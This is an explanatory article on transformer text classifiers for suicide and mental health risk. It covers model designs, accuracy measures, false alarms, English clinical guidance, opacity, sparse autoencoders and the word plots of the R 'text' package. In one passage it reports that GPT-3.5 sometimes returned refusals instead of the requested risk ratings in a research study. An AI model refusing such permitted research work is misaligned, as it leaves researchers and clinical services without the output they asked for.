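# Explaining transformer text classifiers in mental health risk assessment, and what explanations do to clinicians' trust

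## What do text classifiers do in mental health risk assessment?

A text classifier is a computer model that takes in writing or transcribed speech and returns a category or a score. In mental health research, the score usually represents a person's risk of suicide, self-harm or psychosis. The input might be an answer to a set question, a chat with a crisis helpline or a psychiatrist's admission note. The output might be a number between 0 and 1, a point on a rating scale, or a label such as "moderate risk". Most recent classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each word based on the words around it. They contain millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one patient scored higher than another. Researchers therefore attach explanations to the scores, such as highlighted words, plots of vocabulary, lists of topics or a reason in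 ordinary sentences.

How useful an explanation is to a clinician depends first on what the classifier's score means. Some "suicide risk" scores estimate how an expert would judge the text. Others estimate the chance that the person will later harm themselves or die. People often use the same words for both, but a model can do well at the first task and badly at the second.

### From a patient's words to a score

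Suppose a patient answers the question "How have things been this week?" with these invented lines:

> I'm still not sleeping. My sister rings on Sundays and I say I'm fine. I gave the dog to next door because he needs someone who gets up in the morning. They'd all cope better without me.

A clinician would probably notice the dog and the last sentence, and ask about both. Software begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model then assigns each token an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. At first, "fine" gets the same list wherever it occurs. In each successive layer, the transformer recalculates every token's list as a weighted mixture that draws on the other tokens, a step called attention. By the last layer, the embedding of "fine" in "I say I'm fine" differs from the one in "I'm fine, thanks". Older methods that only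 counted words could not make that distinction, because "fine" appears once in both.

Two families of transformer are common in this field, RoBERTa and OpenAI's GPT models. Facebook's researchers released RoBERTa in 2019 as a retrained version of Google's BERT. It learned by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, and it produces embeddings, not prose. GPT models learned by predicting the next token from the ones before it, so they can write, and a user can ask one for a rating.

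### Three ways to build the classifier

The cheapest design leaves the transformer as it came and trains only a small statistical model on top. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* follows this recipe. The researchers ran each participant's answers through an off-the-shelf model of about 335 million parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), which gave every token an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They averaged the token embeddings within each answer, so that a short answer and a long one both became a single list of 1,024. They then laid the lists for the different answers end to end and fed the result to a ridge regression, which computes

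score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the embedding numbers and the w's are weights. The fitting procedure picks the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). The penalty holds the weights down, which matters when each person contributes a thousand or more numbers and the study may have only a few hundred people.

Fine-tuning changes the transformer itself. The training software compares the model's output with a human label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the training set. In *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2023) fine-tuned two smaller variants of BERT on Reddit posts. They combined each user's posts into a single text, used four labels ranging from no risk to high risk, and trained on 561 users and tested on 172.

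Ghanadian and colleagues also tried the third design, in which researchers train nothing and instead write instructions (a prompt) for a generative model. They gave GPT-3.5 the same four definitions the human annotators had used, numbered 0 to 3, and instructed it to answer with only the number. A second version of the prompt added two worked examples for each level. The better of the fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-3.5, which sometimes returned a refusal instead of a rating. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, led to more refusals but more accurate ratings on the texts it did rate. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 2023 ranking is weak evidence about current models. The refusals matter more, since a clinical service would have to decide what to do with a patient who has no score.

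Prompted designs also require the researcher to make many small choices. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* tested 2024 versions of OpenAI's and Google's models on patients' narratives. It used two example narratives per class because one gave worse results and more than two gave no further benefit.

### What the models read, and what they learn to reproduce

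The texts being classified differ in who wrote them and for whom. Some are answers to set questions, which have the advantage that everyone responds to the same questions. Others are crisis chats, in which people in distress write to a counsellor. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* studies chats from a German helpline for young people. Interview transcripts record speech, and their content depends partly on what the interviewer chose to ask.

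Clinical notes are different because the clinician wrote them, and they may contain few of the patient's own words. In *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, researchers in Dresden ran Llama-2 on 100 psychiatric admission notes. Each note already contained the admitting clinician's assessment of suicidality, in free wording and often with a negation, and the model's task was to find that assessment. This is useful for searching records but adds no new information about the patient.

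Much of the research still uses social media posts, which are plentiful and public. *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026) is an entry in a competition that sorts Reddit posts into four levels: indicator (no explicit mention of suicide), ideation, behavior and attempt. "Attempt" means that the post reports a recent or past attempt, so a model that gets this label right has recognised a report rather than predicted a future attempt. As a form of explanation, systems must also extract the phrases that support the rating and select the relevant items from a list of 24 suicide-related factors. These two tasks together make up 60% of the final mark.

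A model learns to reproduce a label, which is either the person's own score on a questionnaire, a rating by an expert who read the text or met the patient, or an event recorded in a hospital or death register. Registered events are the rarest and slowest to collect, but they are the only labels that directly test a forecast of what happens to the patient.

### How researchers measure success

When the label is a number on a scale, researchers usually report the correlation, r, between the model's scores and the labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. An r of 0.7 means that the line accounts for about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). Correlation is unaffected by a constant error, so a model that rated every patient two points too low could still reach an r of 1.

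The usual measure of performance for a yes-or-no label is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To act on the scores, a service has to pick a cut-off. At that cut-off, sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

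*Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT models with five mental health professionals, who rated 125 journal entries as no, low, moderate or high risk. By consensus, the professionals rated 50 entries as moderate or high risk, which counted as "intervene". Against that consensus, the combined verdict of five GPT models had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%, which works out at 47 of the 50 entries caught and 7 of the other 75 wrongly flagged. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a specificity of only 47%, while the newer models ranged from 87% to 92%.

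### Why agreement with an expert is not prediction

Agreement was impressively high, but these figures don't measure how well the models predict who would go on to attempt suicide, because the 125 patients were fictional. To protect privacy, Holley and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini write the entries. It was also one of the five models that rated them, all from the same company. Several members of the team work for NeuroFlow, whose journaling platform supplied the prompts. The five professionals whose ratings served as the standard agreed on the exact level only 56% of the time, and their agreement was barely better than chance on the 42 entries where they felt least sure.

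Other tests on real conversations have found weaker agreement. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had an open model, Mixtral, fill in a nurses' suicide risk scale for 100 chats from a youth crisis line that four experts had also rated. With the temperature at zero and no examples in the prompt, the model gave identical high-risk ratings every time it repeated the task, but its agreement with the experts was only moderate overall and poor on some of the clinically critical items. The researchers conclude that such models are suitable for initial screening at most.

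A model that agreed perfectly with expert ratings would still predict no better than the experts, who forecast suicidal behaviour poorly. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a 2025 study of nearly 90,000 patients in which clinicians' estimates of the risk of an attempt reached an AUC of 0.60 in emergency departments. In real services, a high rating brings help that may prevent an attempt, so a rating that later looks like a false alarm may have been correct when the clinician made it.

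Text models appear to perform much less well when researchers use deaths as the label. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) reports a best AUC of 0.644 from the text of US veterans' notes. This was a hard comparison, because each veteran who died was matched with living veterans whom an existing model had rated at the same risk.

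### Most flags are false alarms

A clinician looking at a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to have the outcome. The positive predictive value gives this probability, which neither sensitivity nor specificity does. It is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the outcome is.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 10 will attempt suicide in the coming year, a prevalence of 1%. A model with 80% sensitivity flags 8 of the 10 and misses 2. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99 people. The clinician therefore receives 107 flags, of which 8 are correct. This is a positive predictive value of 7.5%, meaning about 12 in every 13 flags are false.

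The same arithmetic applies to the GPT test above, where 40% of the entries called for intervention and 87% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of the entries had called for intervention, about 90% of the flags would have been false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Any of those false flags can come with a convincing explanation. The invented patient above wrote about poor sleep, giving away a pet and being a burden to the family. A program could highlight exactly those phrases, and the highlighting could accurately show what raised the score. The patient might still be one of the 99. An explanation can show the clinician what the model responded to, but it does not change the positive predictive value.

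*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, with 35 million records in total, that tested algorithms against suicides or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or registries, and only a few used free text. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, sensitivity was around 46% and specificity was 93% to 95%. At the prevalence found in those studies, 6% of flags for suicide and 17% of flags for self-harm were correct. The algorithms classified more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk.

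The review also calculates how an algorithm slightly better than most of these would perform in different populations. It assumes a positive likelihood ratio of 10, meaning that the model is ten times as likely to flag someone with the outcome as someone without it.

| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
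| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric ward | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The seemingly usable result in the bottom row is for a full year, but clinicians mostly need to know about the next days or weeks. Fewer events occur in that time, so the share of correct flags drops again. Spittal and colleagues note that 2.1% of patients harm themselves in the four weeks after leaving a psychiatric ward. At that rate, even with an algorithm twice as good, only about 30% of flags would be correct.

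Study design can make a classifier look better than it is. Some researchers assemble a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, which sets the prevalence at 50% and inflates the positive predictive value. For self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.93 in studies that selected cases and controls and 0.80 in studies that followed a whole group. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so the lower figures also deserve some caution.

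### What clinical guidance says

In England, *Self-harm* (2024), guideline NG225 from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, tells professionals not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also rules out sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. It recommends instead an assessment of the person's needs and a "risk formulation", an account of what makes that person more or less safe. NICE published the guideline in September 2022 and last reviewed it in August 2024, changing only the presentation. It is not mandatory, though NICE expects professionals to take it fully into account.

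NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, applies to all mental health practitioners in England. It calls static risk categories "unacceptable" and asks services to remove them from their electronic records. Its main argument is that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It also says that four out of five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact.

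Clinicians' ratings can carry some information even when most deaths occur among patients rated low or no risk. If that group includes 95% of patients and 80% of the deaths, the remaining 5% of patients die at nearly five times the rate of the rest. The ratings would still miss most of the deaths. The pooled algorithms show the same pattern, which is a good reason not to withhold care from people with low scores.

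Not everybody accepts the ban. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's review admitted very little evidence and drew stronger conclusions than that evidence supported. There is also an economic case for tools. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a follow-up contact programme could pay for itself with a test that caught only 17% of cases, if its specificity was 95%. They reply that such a test sends help to a few people and misses most of those who need it, even though several treatments after self-harm work without sorting patients first. They found the algorithms no more accurate than the old questionnaires and saw no reason to change the guidelines.

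American guidance is less uniform. Spittal and colleagues report that the Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen patients for suicide risk, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends that behavioural health services screen every patient over 12 for suicidal thoughts.

The English documents do not discuss text classifiers, but their wording very likely applies to a model that labels a patient's message "high risk" and determines their treatment on that basis. A model that picks out what the patient wrote about sleep, isolation or debt, for the clinician to raise in conversation, is more consistent with the documents. Spittal and colleagues suggest research along these lines, to identify risk factors that treatment could change.

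### What is in clinical use

REACH VET, the best-known working programme, predicts suicide risk from structured health-record data rather than text. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs it using a logistic regression, an older and simpler kind of model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the inputs as diagnoses, use of services, recorded suicidal thoughts and other items already stored in tables. The model estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 12 months, and the VA uses these estimates to rank patients within each facility.

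Psychiatric Times reports that the programme flags the top 0.1% of veterans, that flagged veterans receive safety planning and closer contact, and that documented suicide attempts fell by 5% after adjustment. According to Think Global Health, the effect on deaths is still under evaluation. The benefit should be credited to the whole programme, including outreach, rather than to the accuracy of the score, and it is not evidence about transformers.

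Similar record-based models are under discussion for emergency departments. In that setting, the study of nearly 90,000 patients found that adding up to 87 items from the record to clinicians' estimates raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.76. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no settled way to combine such models with the screening questions hospitals already ask.

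Text models are mostly still at the research stage. Dimambro and colleagues tested whether word counts and word lists from the clinical notes of veterans who died in 2017 and 2018 could improve on REACH VET. The gains were largest among patients whom REACH VET had ranked as low or moderate risk, which is encouraging because most of the deaths in the sample came from those tiers. But the study looked back at old records, and no clinician acted on the scores. The tests on crisis chats and Reddit posts described above were also retrospective.

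Some services probably already screen text. Holley and colleagues write that simpler language processing has supported crisis response on digital health platforms, and present GPT models as the next step for handling the volume of text that patients type there. Companies have no general duty to publish which model they use on those entries, so the research literature is a poor guide to how many companies use one. The published test of GPT models on NeuroFlow's journaling prompts used only invented entries.

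## Why can the reasons for a score not be read off the model?

RoBERTa is public, so anyone can download it, run it on a patient's message and inspect every number it computes on the way to the score. But hardly any of those numbers stand for something a clinician would recognise, so seeing them does not explain why a particular patient scored high.

### One text through RoBERTa-large

Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, asked 963 people whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks. Each person answered in several formats, including a paragraph of free text. The model predicts scores on depression and worry questionnaires, but the calculation would be the same for suicide risk.

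The design requires the least computation of the three described earlier. It applies a ridge regression to the averaged token embeddings of an unchanged transformer, RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers. Each layer gives every token a new list of 1,024 numbers, so a text of 50 tokens produces about 1.2 million numbers. The regression uses only the average of the lists from the second-to-last layer, which earlier studies had found to work well for this kind of task.

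Predictions from the free-text paragraphs correlated at 0.69 with a standard nine-item depression questionnaire. Gu and colleagues then froze their models, registered them publicly and tested them on 145 new people recruited 41 months after the first group. The correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79, so the method also worked on new people.

### The score splits exactly into one term per token

If e is the averaged list and w the list of weights, the regression formula shortens to

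score = b + w·e

where w·e means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Since e is the average of the n token embeddings e₁, e₂, … eₙ, the score can also be written as

score = b + (w·e₁)/n + (w·e₂)/n + … + (w·eₙ)/n

Every token has its own term, and the terms and the constant add up to the score with nothing left over. (If the last step is a logistic regression, the same split holds for the log-odds but not for the probability.)

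In an invented example, each token has two numbers instead of 1,024. The text is "I say I'm fine", each word counts as one token, the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is 8.

| Word | Embedding | w·e | Contribution (w·e ÷ 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| say | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.75 |
| I'm | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.25 |
| fine | (2, −4) | 8 | 2 |

The contributions add up to 3, so the score is 11. The sum assigns two of those 3 points to "fine", but the word only has the embedding (2, −4) because "I say" comes before it. In "I'm fine, thanks" its embedding might be (−1, 2), which gives a w·e of −4 and lowers the score. The two points therefore belong to the whole phrase. In a longer message, the term for "fine" could also include some effect of a sentence about giving away a dog, and the sum wouldn't show how much.

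The split also does not predict how the score would change if someone edited the text. Suppose the patient had written only "I'm fine". The transformer would recalculate both embeddings. If "fine" now came out at (−1, 2) and "I'm" did not change, the score would be 8 + (1 − 4)/2 = 6.5, whereas the terms in the table would give 8 + (1 + 8)/2 = 12.5. Attribution methods are attempts to give each word a more defensible share of the score.

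The score can also be split into 1,024 terms, one for each position in the list. This is no more helpful, because nobody knows what position 300 measures, and it may not measure any one thing. If we rotate all the embeddings in the same way, as we might turn the axes of a graph, and rotate the weights to match, the individual numbers change but every score and the ridge penalty on the weights stay the same. The original positions are therefore just one of infinitely many sets of axes that would work equally well in the regression.

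### Fine-tuned models, and models behind an interface

In the design above, everything learned from the questionnaires is in the 1,024 weights and the constant. Fine-tuning spreads that learning across every layer, so there is no small, separate part to inspect. The standard RoBERTa classifier also skips the averaging step and calculates the score from the embedding of a single marker at the start of the text. By the last layer, that embedding has drawn on all the other tokens, so the score no longer splits exactly into one term per word. Researchers who fine-tune a model do have its weights, however, so they can record any layer, alter it and run the text again.

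Researchers who use a GPT model through a commercial interface send text and get text back, but the company keeps the weights and can change the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists silent updates, random sampling and rounding in the computer's arithmetic among the reasons the same prompt and settings can produce different answers. It advises researchers to repeat their tests even with the temperature at zero. Researchers can request a specific dated version, as *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* did, but only for as long as the company offers it.

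A new version of a model can shift all of its scores. In *Beyond human expertise*, an early ChatGPT's ratings of suicide attempt risk in written case descriptions fell between the 5th and 22nd percentiles of professionals' ratings. *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023) then compared two versions on similar cases. According to *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, a systematic review, GPT-4's ratings of attempt risk almost exactly matched the professionals' average, while GPT-3.5 generally underestimated the risk. A service that had chosen its cut-off using GPT-3.5 would have needed a different cut-off for GPT-4.

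A model's answers can also depend on how people access it. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that chatbots gave direct answers to 24.8% of the highest-risk questions about suicide through the programming interface, and to 4.6% in the consumer apps. Although these were answers to questions rather than risk ratings, a model that a clinician tries out in its app may not behave as it did in a published test.

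### How much ratings change with the prompt

Thomas and colleagues had Mixtral rate chats from a youth crisis line using three styles of prompt. The first contained only the question from the rating scale, the second added worked examples, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model answered 16 yes-or-no items, such as whether the young person had a suicide plan, and the weighted total determined the risk level. For each risk level assigned by the experts, the table shows the share of chats that the model placed at the same level with the temperature set to zero.

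| Level according to experts | Question only | With examples | Step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| High | 5% | 48% | 23% |
| Very high | 6% | 31% | 30% |

With only about 25 chats at each level, the smaller differences mean little. The difference between 5% and 48% is too large to dismiss, and it came from changing the prompt while keeping the same model and chats. It also helps explain why the question-only prompt gave such consistent high-risk ratings, because the model almost never used the two highest levels.

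Temperature had a large effect too. Thomas and colleagues ran each item 30 times and measured how consistent the model's outputs were, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For moderate risk, agreement under step-by-step prompting fell from 0.98 at temperature zero to 0.27 at temperature one. The team ran Mixtral, whose weights are public, on a machine it controlled, so access to the weights does not prevent this kind of instability.

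Rewording a detailed prompt may affect results less than changing the procedure. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested models on 516 Reddit posts that a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels. They report macro F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each level and averages the results across levels. The best possible score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.508 and 0.526 with three versions of a full clinical prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.562 to 0.435 when asked to reason before answering. On a second set of 405 short statements written by a clinician, the same request raised its accuracy from 72% to 77%, so reasoning first did not consistently help or harm.

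The small spread on Gemini is encouraging, but it only compares averages. Two prompts can have the same macro F1 and still disagree about many individual posts, and those disagreements matter to the people who wrote them. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the labels and the prompt, so a higher result means closer agreement with one clinician, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge.

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models rate the risk of psychiatric hospitalisation for 50 invented patients, each described by 15 clinical facts. They then added irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. The ratings changed most when they added the first five. Part of that jump is probably an artefact, because the study measures the absolute distance from each patient's first rating. That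 distance starts at zero, so random variation between runs would increase it at the first step even if the details had no effect.

The results also differed more between models than the abstract suggests. GPT-4o mini became steadily less stable under all four prompts as details accumulated, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant trend under three of them. A prompt that required formal, causal reasoning had clear effects on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, but its reported effect on Llama 3.3 (p = 0.042) is not significant at the paper's corrected threshold of about 0.004.

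Psychologists have found similar problems outside risk assessment. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites work in which trivial changes, such as relabelling the answer options, led models to change more than 70% of their answers. That is an extreme case, but a prompted score depends only partly on the patient's words, so a full explanation would also have to include the prompt, the settings and the model version.

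### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates several meanings of "opaque" as applied to algorithms. One is secrecy. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main GPT models private, but could end this secrecy by releasing them. Another is the reader's lack of expertise. A nurse who has never studied regression cannot follow the calculation by Gu and colleagues, but a short course would teach them how.

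Neither remedy would make RoBERTa's reasons readable, since its weights are already public and even the experts who study it cannot read its reasons from them. Size is only part of the problem. A regression on 1,024 named items from a health record, such as past admissions and current prescriptions, would be tedious to check, but each weight would apply to something a clinician could discuss. The regression on RoBERTa's averages is just as long, but its weights apply to numbers that have no names. Burrell attributes this deeper opacity to the mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason with meanings. That seems right for text classifiers, and it explains why transparency about code and weights, although useful for other reasons, will not explain a patient's score.

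### Are clinicians any less opaque?

A common reply is that clinicians are black boxes too, and patients often experience them that way. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes people who answer questions about suicidal thoughts without understanding what will happen to the information, and others who are hospitalized against their will with little idea why.

Clinicians may not know their own reasons either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that position had influenced them.

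So it would be inconsistent to reject a model only because its inner workings are unknown. But a colleague can ask a clinician whether the dog affected her rating and mention that the patient is moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and she can then reconsider. She also records her reasons in the notes, where a supervisor or a coroner can hold her to them. Even if those reasons don't accurately describe her thinking, they commit her to claims about the patient that other people can check.

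A researcher can delete a sentence from a text and run the model again, as often as necessary, to see how the score changes. This is impossible with a clinician who has already read the text, so the model may well be easier to study if the aim is to discover what drives the ratings. But the model cannot take responsibility for its score, and the clinician who acts on it has to answer for a judgement that she can only partly explain.

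### Searching for features inside the network

Some researchers are trying to replace the unlabelled numbers inside a model with ones that have meanings. They start from a hypothesis called superposition. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) summarises it, a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. A single unit then responds in several unrelated contexts, so researchers learn little from looking at it alone.

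A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns an embedding x into a much longer list f, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds x from f. Training minimises

(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The second part penalises using many entries at once. With luck, each entry, or feature, comes to respond to one recognisable thing. A regression on features could then produce an account such as "two points from the feature that is most active in passages about being a burden".

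At least one study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026), has applied this method to suicide risk. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, one on real Reddit posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and posts that ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected topics. They expanded the 768 numbers per token into 4,096 features and assigned each feature to the topic on which it was most active. They then measured the difference in direction between each topic's average feature pattern and that of unrelated Reddit posts, where 0 means the same direction. From the first model to the second, this difference rose from 0.024 to 0.239 for racism and from 0.015 to 0.199 for immigration, but barely changed for hopelessness.

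This could be a useful check on what a classifier has failed to learn, because a model that barely separates posts about racism from ordinary chat may also miss the distress in them. But the topic posts in the test were synthetic and the comparison posts were real. The second model had trained on synthetic posts, so some of its advantage may come from recognising ChatGPT's style. Ghanadian and colleagues also say that the distances do not show whether a feature affects the prediction. Testing that would require switching the feature off and seeing whether the score changes, which they leave to future work.

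Autoencoders often have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is too many to inspect and name by hand. Researchers therefore use automated tools to describe them, but these tools are prone to inaccuracy. Some features may also appear related to risk only by chance. If someone tested 4,096 meaningless features against a risk label at the usual 5% threshold, about 200 would seem to be related to it.

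For now, the method is better suited to developers auditing a classifier than to a clinician asking about one patient. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outside researchers cannot apply it to a GPT model they can use only through an interface.

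## What do word projections and topic clusters show?

The weights in a regression on RoBERTa's embeddings apply to unlabeled numbers, so many researchers instead plot the words that people with high scores tended to write. A word projection places words along a line from low to high values of an outcome. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same texts into clusters, and researchers then report which clusters are associated with the outcome. Both kinds of plot mostly describe the people who wrote the texts and can be made without training a classifier, although papers often present them as a view into the classifier.

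### How the "text" package places words on a line

Several of the psychology studies in this area use "text", a free package for the statistical language R. Kjell, Giorgi and Schwartz (2023), in *The Text-Package*, divide its functions into two sets. The core functions, which turn texts into embeddings and train regressions on them, rest on standard methods with empirical support. The word plots belong to the "extended" set, which the paper calls newer and less established. (Kjell has also co-founded a company that uses language analysis to diagnose mental health problems.)

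The paper's name for a word projection is "supervised dimension projection", and it gives these steps:

1. Split the people into two groups by the outcome, for example the quarter with the lowest risk ratings and the quarter with the highest.
2. Average the word embeddings in each group. The two averages are the groups' centroids.
3. Subtract the low centroid from the high one. The result is a direction in the embedding space that runs from low risk to high risk.
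4. Subtract the midpoint between the two centroids from each word's embedding, so that zero lies halfway between the groups.
5. Take the dot product of each word with the direction, the same multiply-and-add step as in the regression.
6. Repeat the calculation with random groups to find out what scores chance alone would produce.
7. Compare each word's score with the chance scores to get a p-value, then correct the p-values for the number of words tested.

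The package's April 2025 build follows the same steps, but some details are clear only from its source file, *R/4_3_textPlotProjection.R*. The code builds each centroid from single words, weighted by how often they occur, not from one average per person, so someone who writes 200 words has ten times as much influence on the direction as someone who writes 20. With the default split into quarters, the middle half of the people don't influence the direction, though words that only they used can still appear in the plot.

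Each word also needs a single position on the plot. RoBERTa gives "fine" a different embedding each time it occurs, so Kjell and colleagues average the embeddings from all its occurrences into one. The function's help page, R Documentation's *Compute Supervised Dimension Projection and related variables for plotting words*, calls these embeddings "decontextualized". Averaging removes most of the sensitivity to context that made the transformer attractive.

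### A worked example

In an invented example with two numbers per word, the high-risk centroid is (0.8, 0.3) and the low-risk centroid is (0.2, 0.5). The direction is the difference, (0.6, −0.2), and the midpoint is (0.5, 0.4).

If "hopeless" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), its dot product with the direction is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.52. This simple version leaves out step 4. The package first subtracts the midpoint, which turns "hopeless" into (0.4, −0.3), so the dot product becomes 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × (−0.2) = 0.30.

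| Word | Embedding | Score without step 4 | Score with step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hopeless | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| tired | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.06 | −0.16 |
| fine | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.06 | −0.28 |

Subtracting the midpoint lowers every score by 0.22, which keeps the words in the same order but moves "tired" from the high-risk side to the low-risk side. The high-risk centroid would score 0.20, so "hopeless" scores higher than the average word in the high-risk group. The scores also grow with the distance between the centroids, which is one reason to be cautious about comparing values between figures, as Kjell and colleagues advise.

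In the example, the position of "hopeless" comes from its embedding, not from how often high-risk people wrote it. A word can appear on the high-risk side because it resembles words that high-risk people wrote, even if low-risk people used it more. The package's manual, *Package ‘text’* (Kjell, Giorgi and Schwartz, 2026), lists options, both off by default, to recolour or remove words that are more frequent on the opposite side of the plot.

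### How far to trust the significance test

The coloured words in these plots are the ones that passed the significance test, and readers naturally take them as the finding. The test in the April 2025 code is weaker than it looks. It creates random groups by pooling all the words from the low and high groups and splitting them randomly in two, but it should arguably shuffle people rather than words.

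The difference matters because one person's words tend to resemble each other. Suppose a man in the high-risk group writes at length about his back pain. In the real data, all his words are in the high-risk group and pull its centroid towards pain. In the shuffled data, his words are split between the two groups and their effects cancel out. The shuffled centroids therefore lie closer together than the centroids of two random groups of people would. As a result, the test underestimates the difference that chance alone can produce, and too many words pass it.

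The tutorial in the 2023 paper suggests that this is a real problem. In its example, 40 people described the harmony in their lives in single words. Of fewer than 300 words, 71 were significant at the low end and 82 at the high end, even after correction for multiple tests. If the split was into quarters, the current default, the direction came from about 20 people, which is very little data for drawing conclusions about half of a vocabulary.

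Two default settings make this worse. The function defaults to 10,000 permutations, run in batches of 50,000. Because one batch exceeds the total, the April 2025 code runs its loop only once. It randomly splits the words into two groups, computes one random direction and projects 50,000 randomly drawn words onto it. An article could accurately report the default of "10,000 permutations" even though the software had shuffled the groups only once. The manual advises users to set the batch size below the number of permutations, but in version 1.9, from June 2026, the default batch size is still larger.

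The other setting is the correction for multiple tests. The manual by Kjell and colleagues lists the default as "holm", a strict correction, but the function's definition sets it to "none", which is what R uses. Without a correction, about 15 of 300 words with no real differences would pass a 5% threshold. The tutorial avoids this by setting a correction explicitly, and readers of other papers should check whether the researchers did the same.

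None of this changes where words appear in a projection, which still describes how these people's vocabulary varied with their scores. But concluding that the same pattern holds for people in general depends on the test.

### How topic clusters work

A topic model starts from the texts alone and ignores the outcome. The one that Nilsson, Schwartz and colleagues use in the alcohol study below is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). It treats every text as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. The probability of a word w in a given text is then

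P(w in the text) = P(topic 1 in the text) × P(w in topic 1) + P(topic 2 in the text) × P(w in topic 2) + …

with one term for each topic. In a common version of the algorithm, the software starts by assigning every occurrence of every word to a random topic. It then goes through the occurrences again and again and reassigns each one, favouring topics that are already frequent in that text and that already contain that word. If the same people tend to write "sleep", "awake" and "tired", the three words gradually collect in one topic. The software numbers the topics but doesn't name them. A researcher looks at the most probable words and chooses a label such as "sleep problems", and another researcher might choose a different one.

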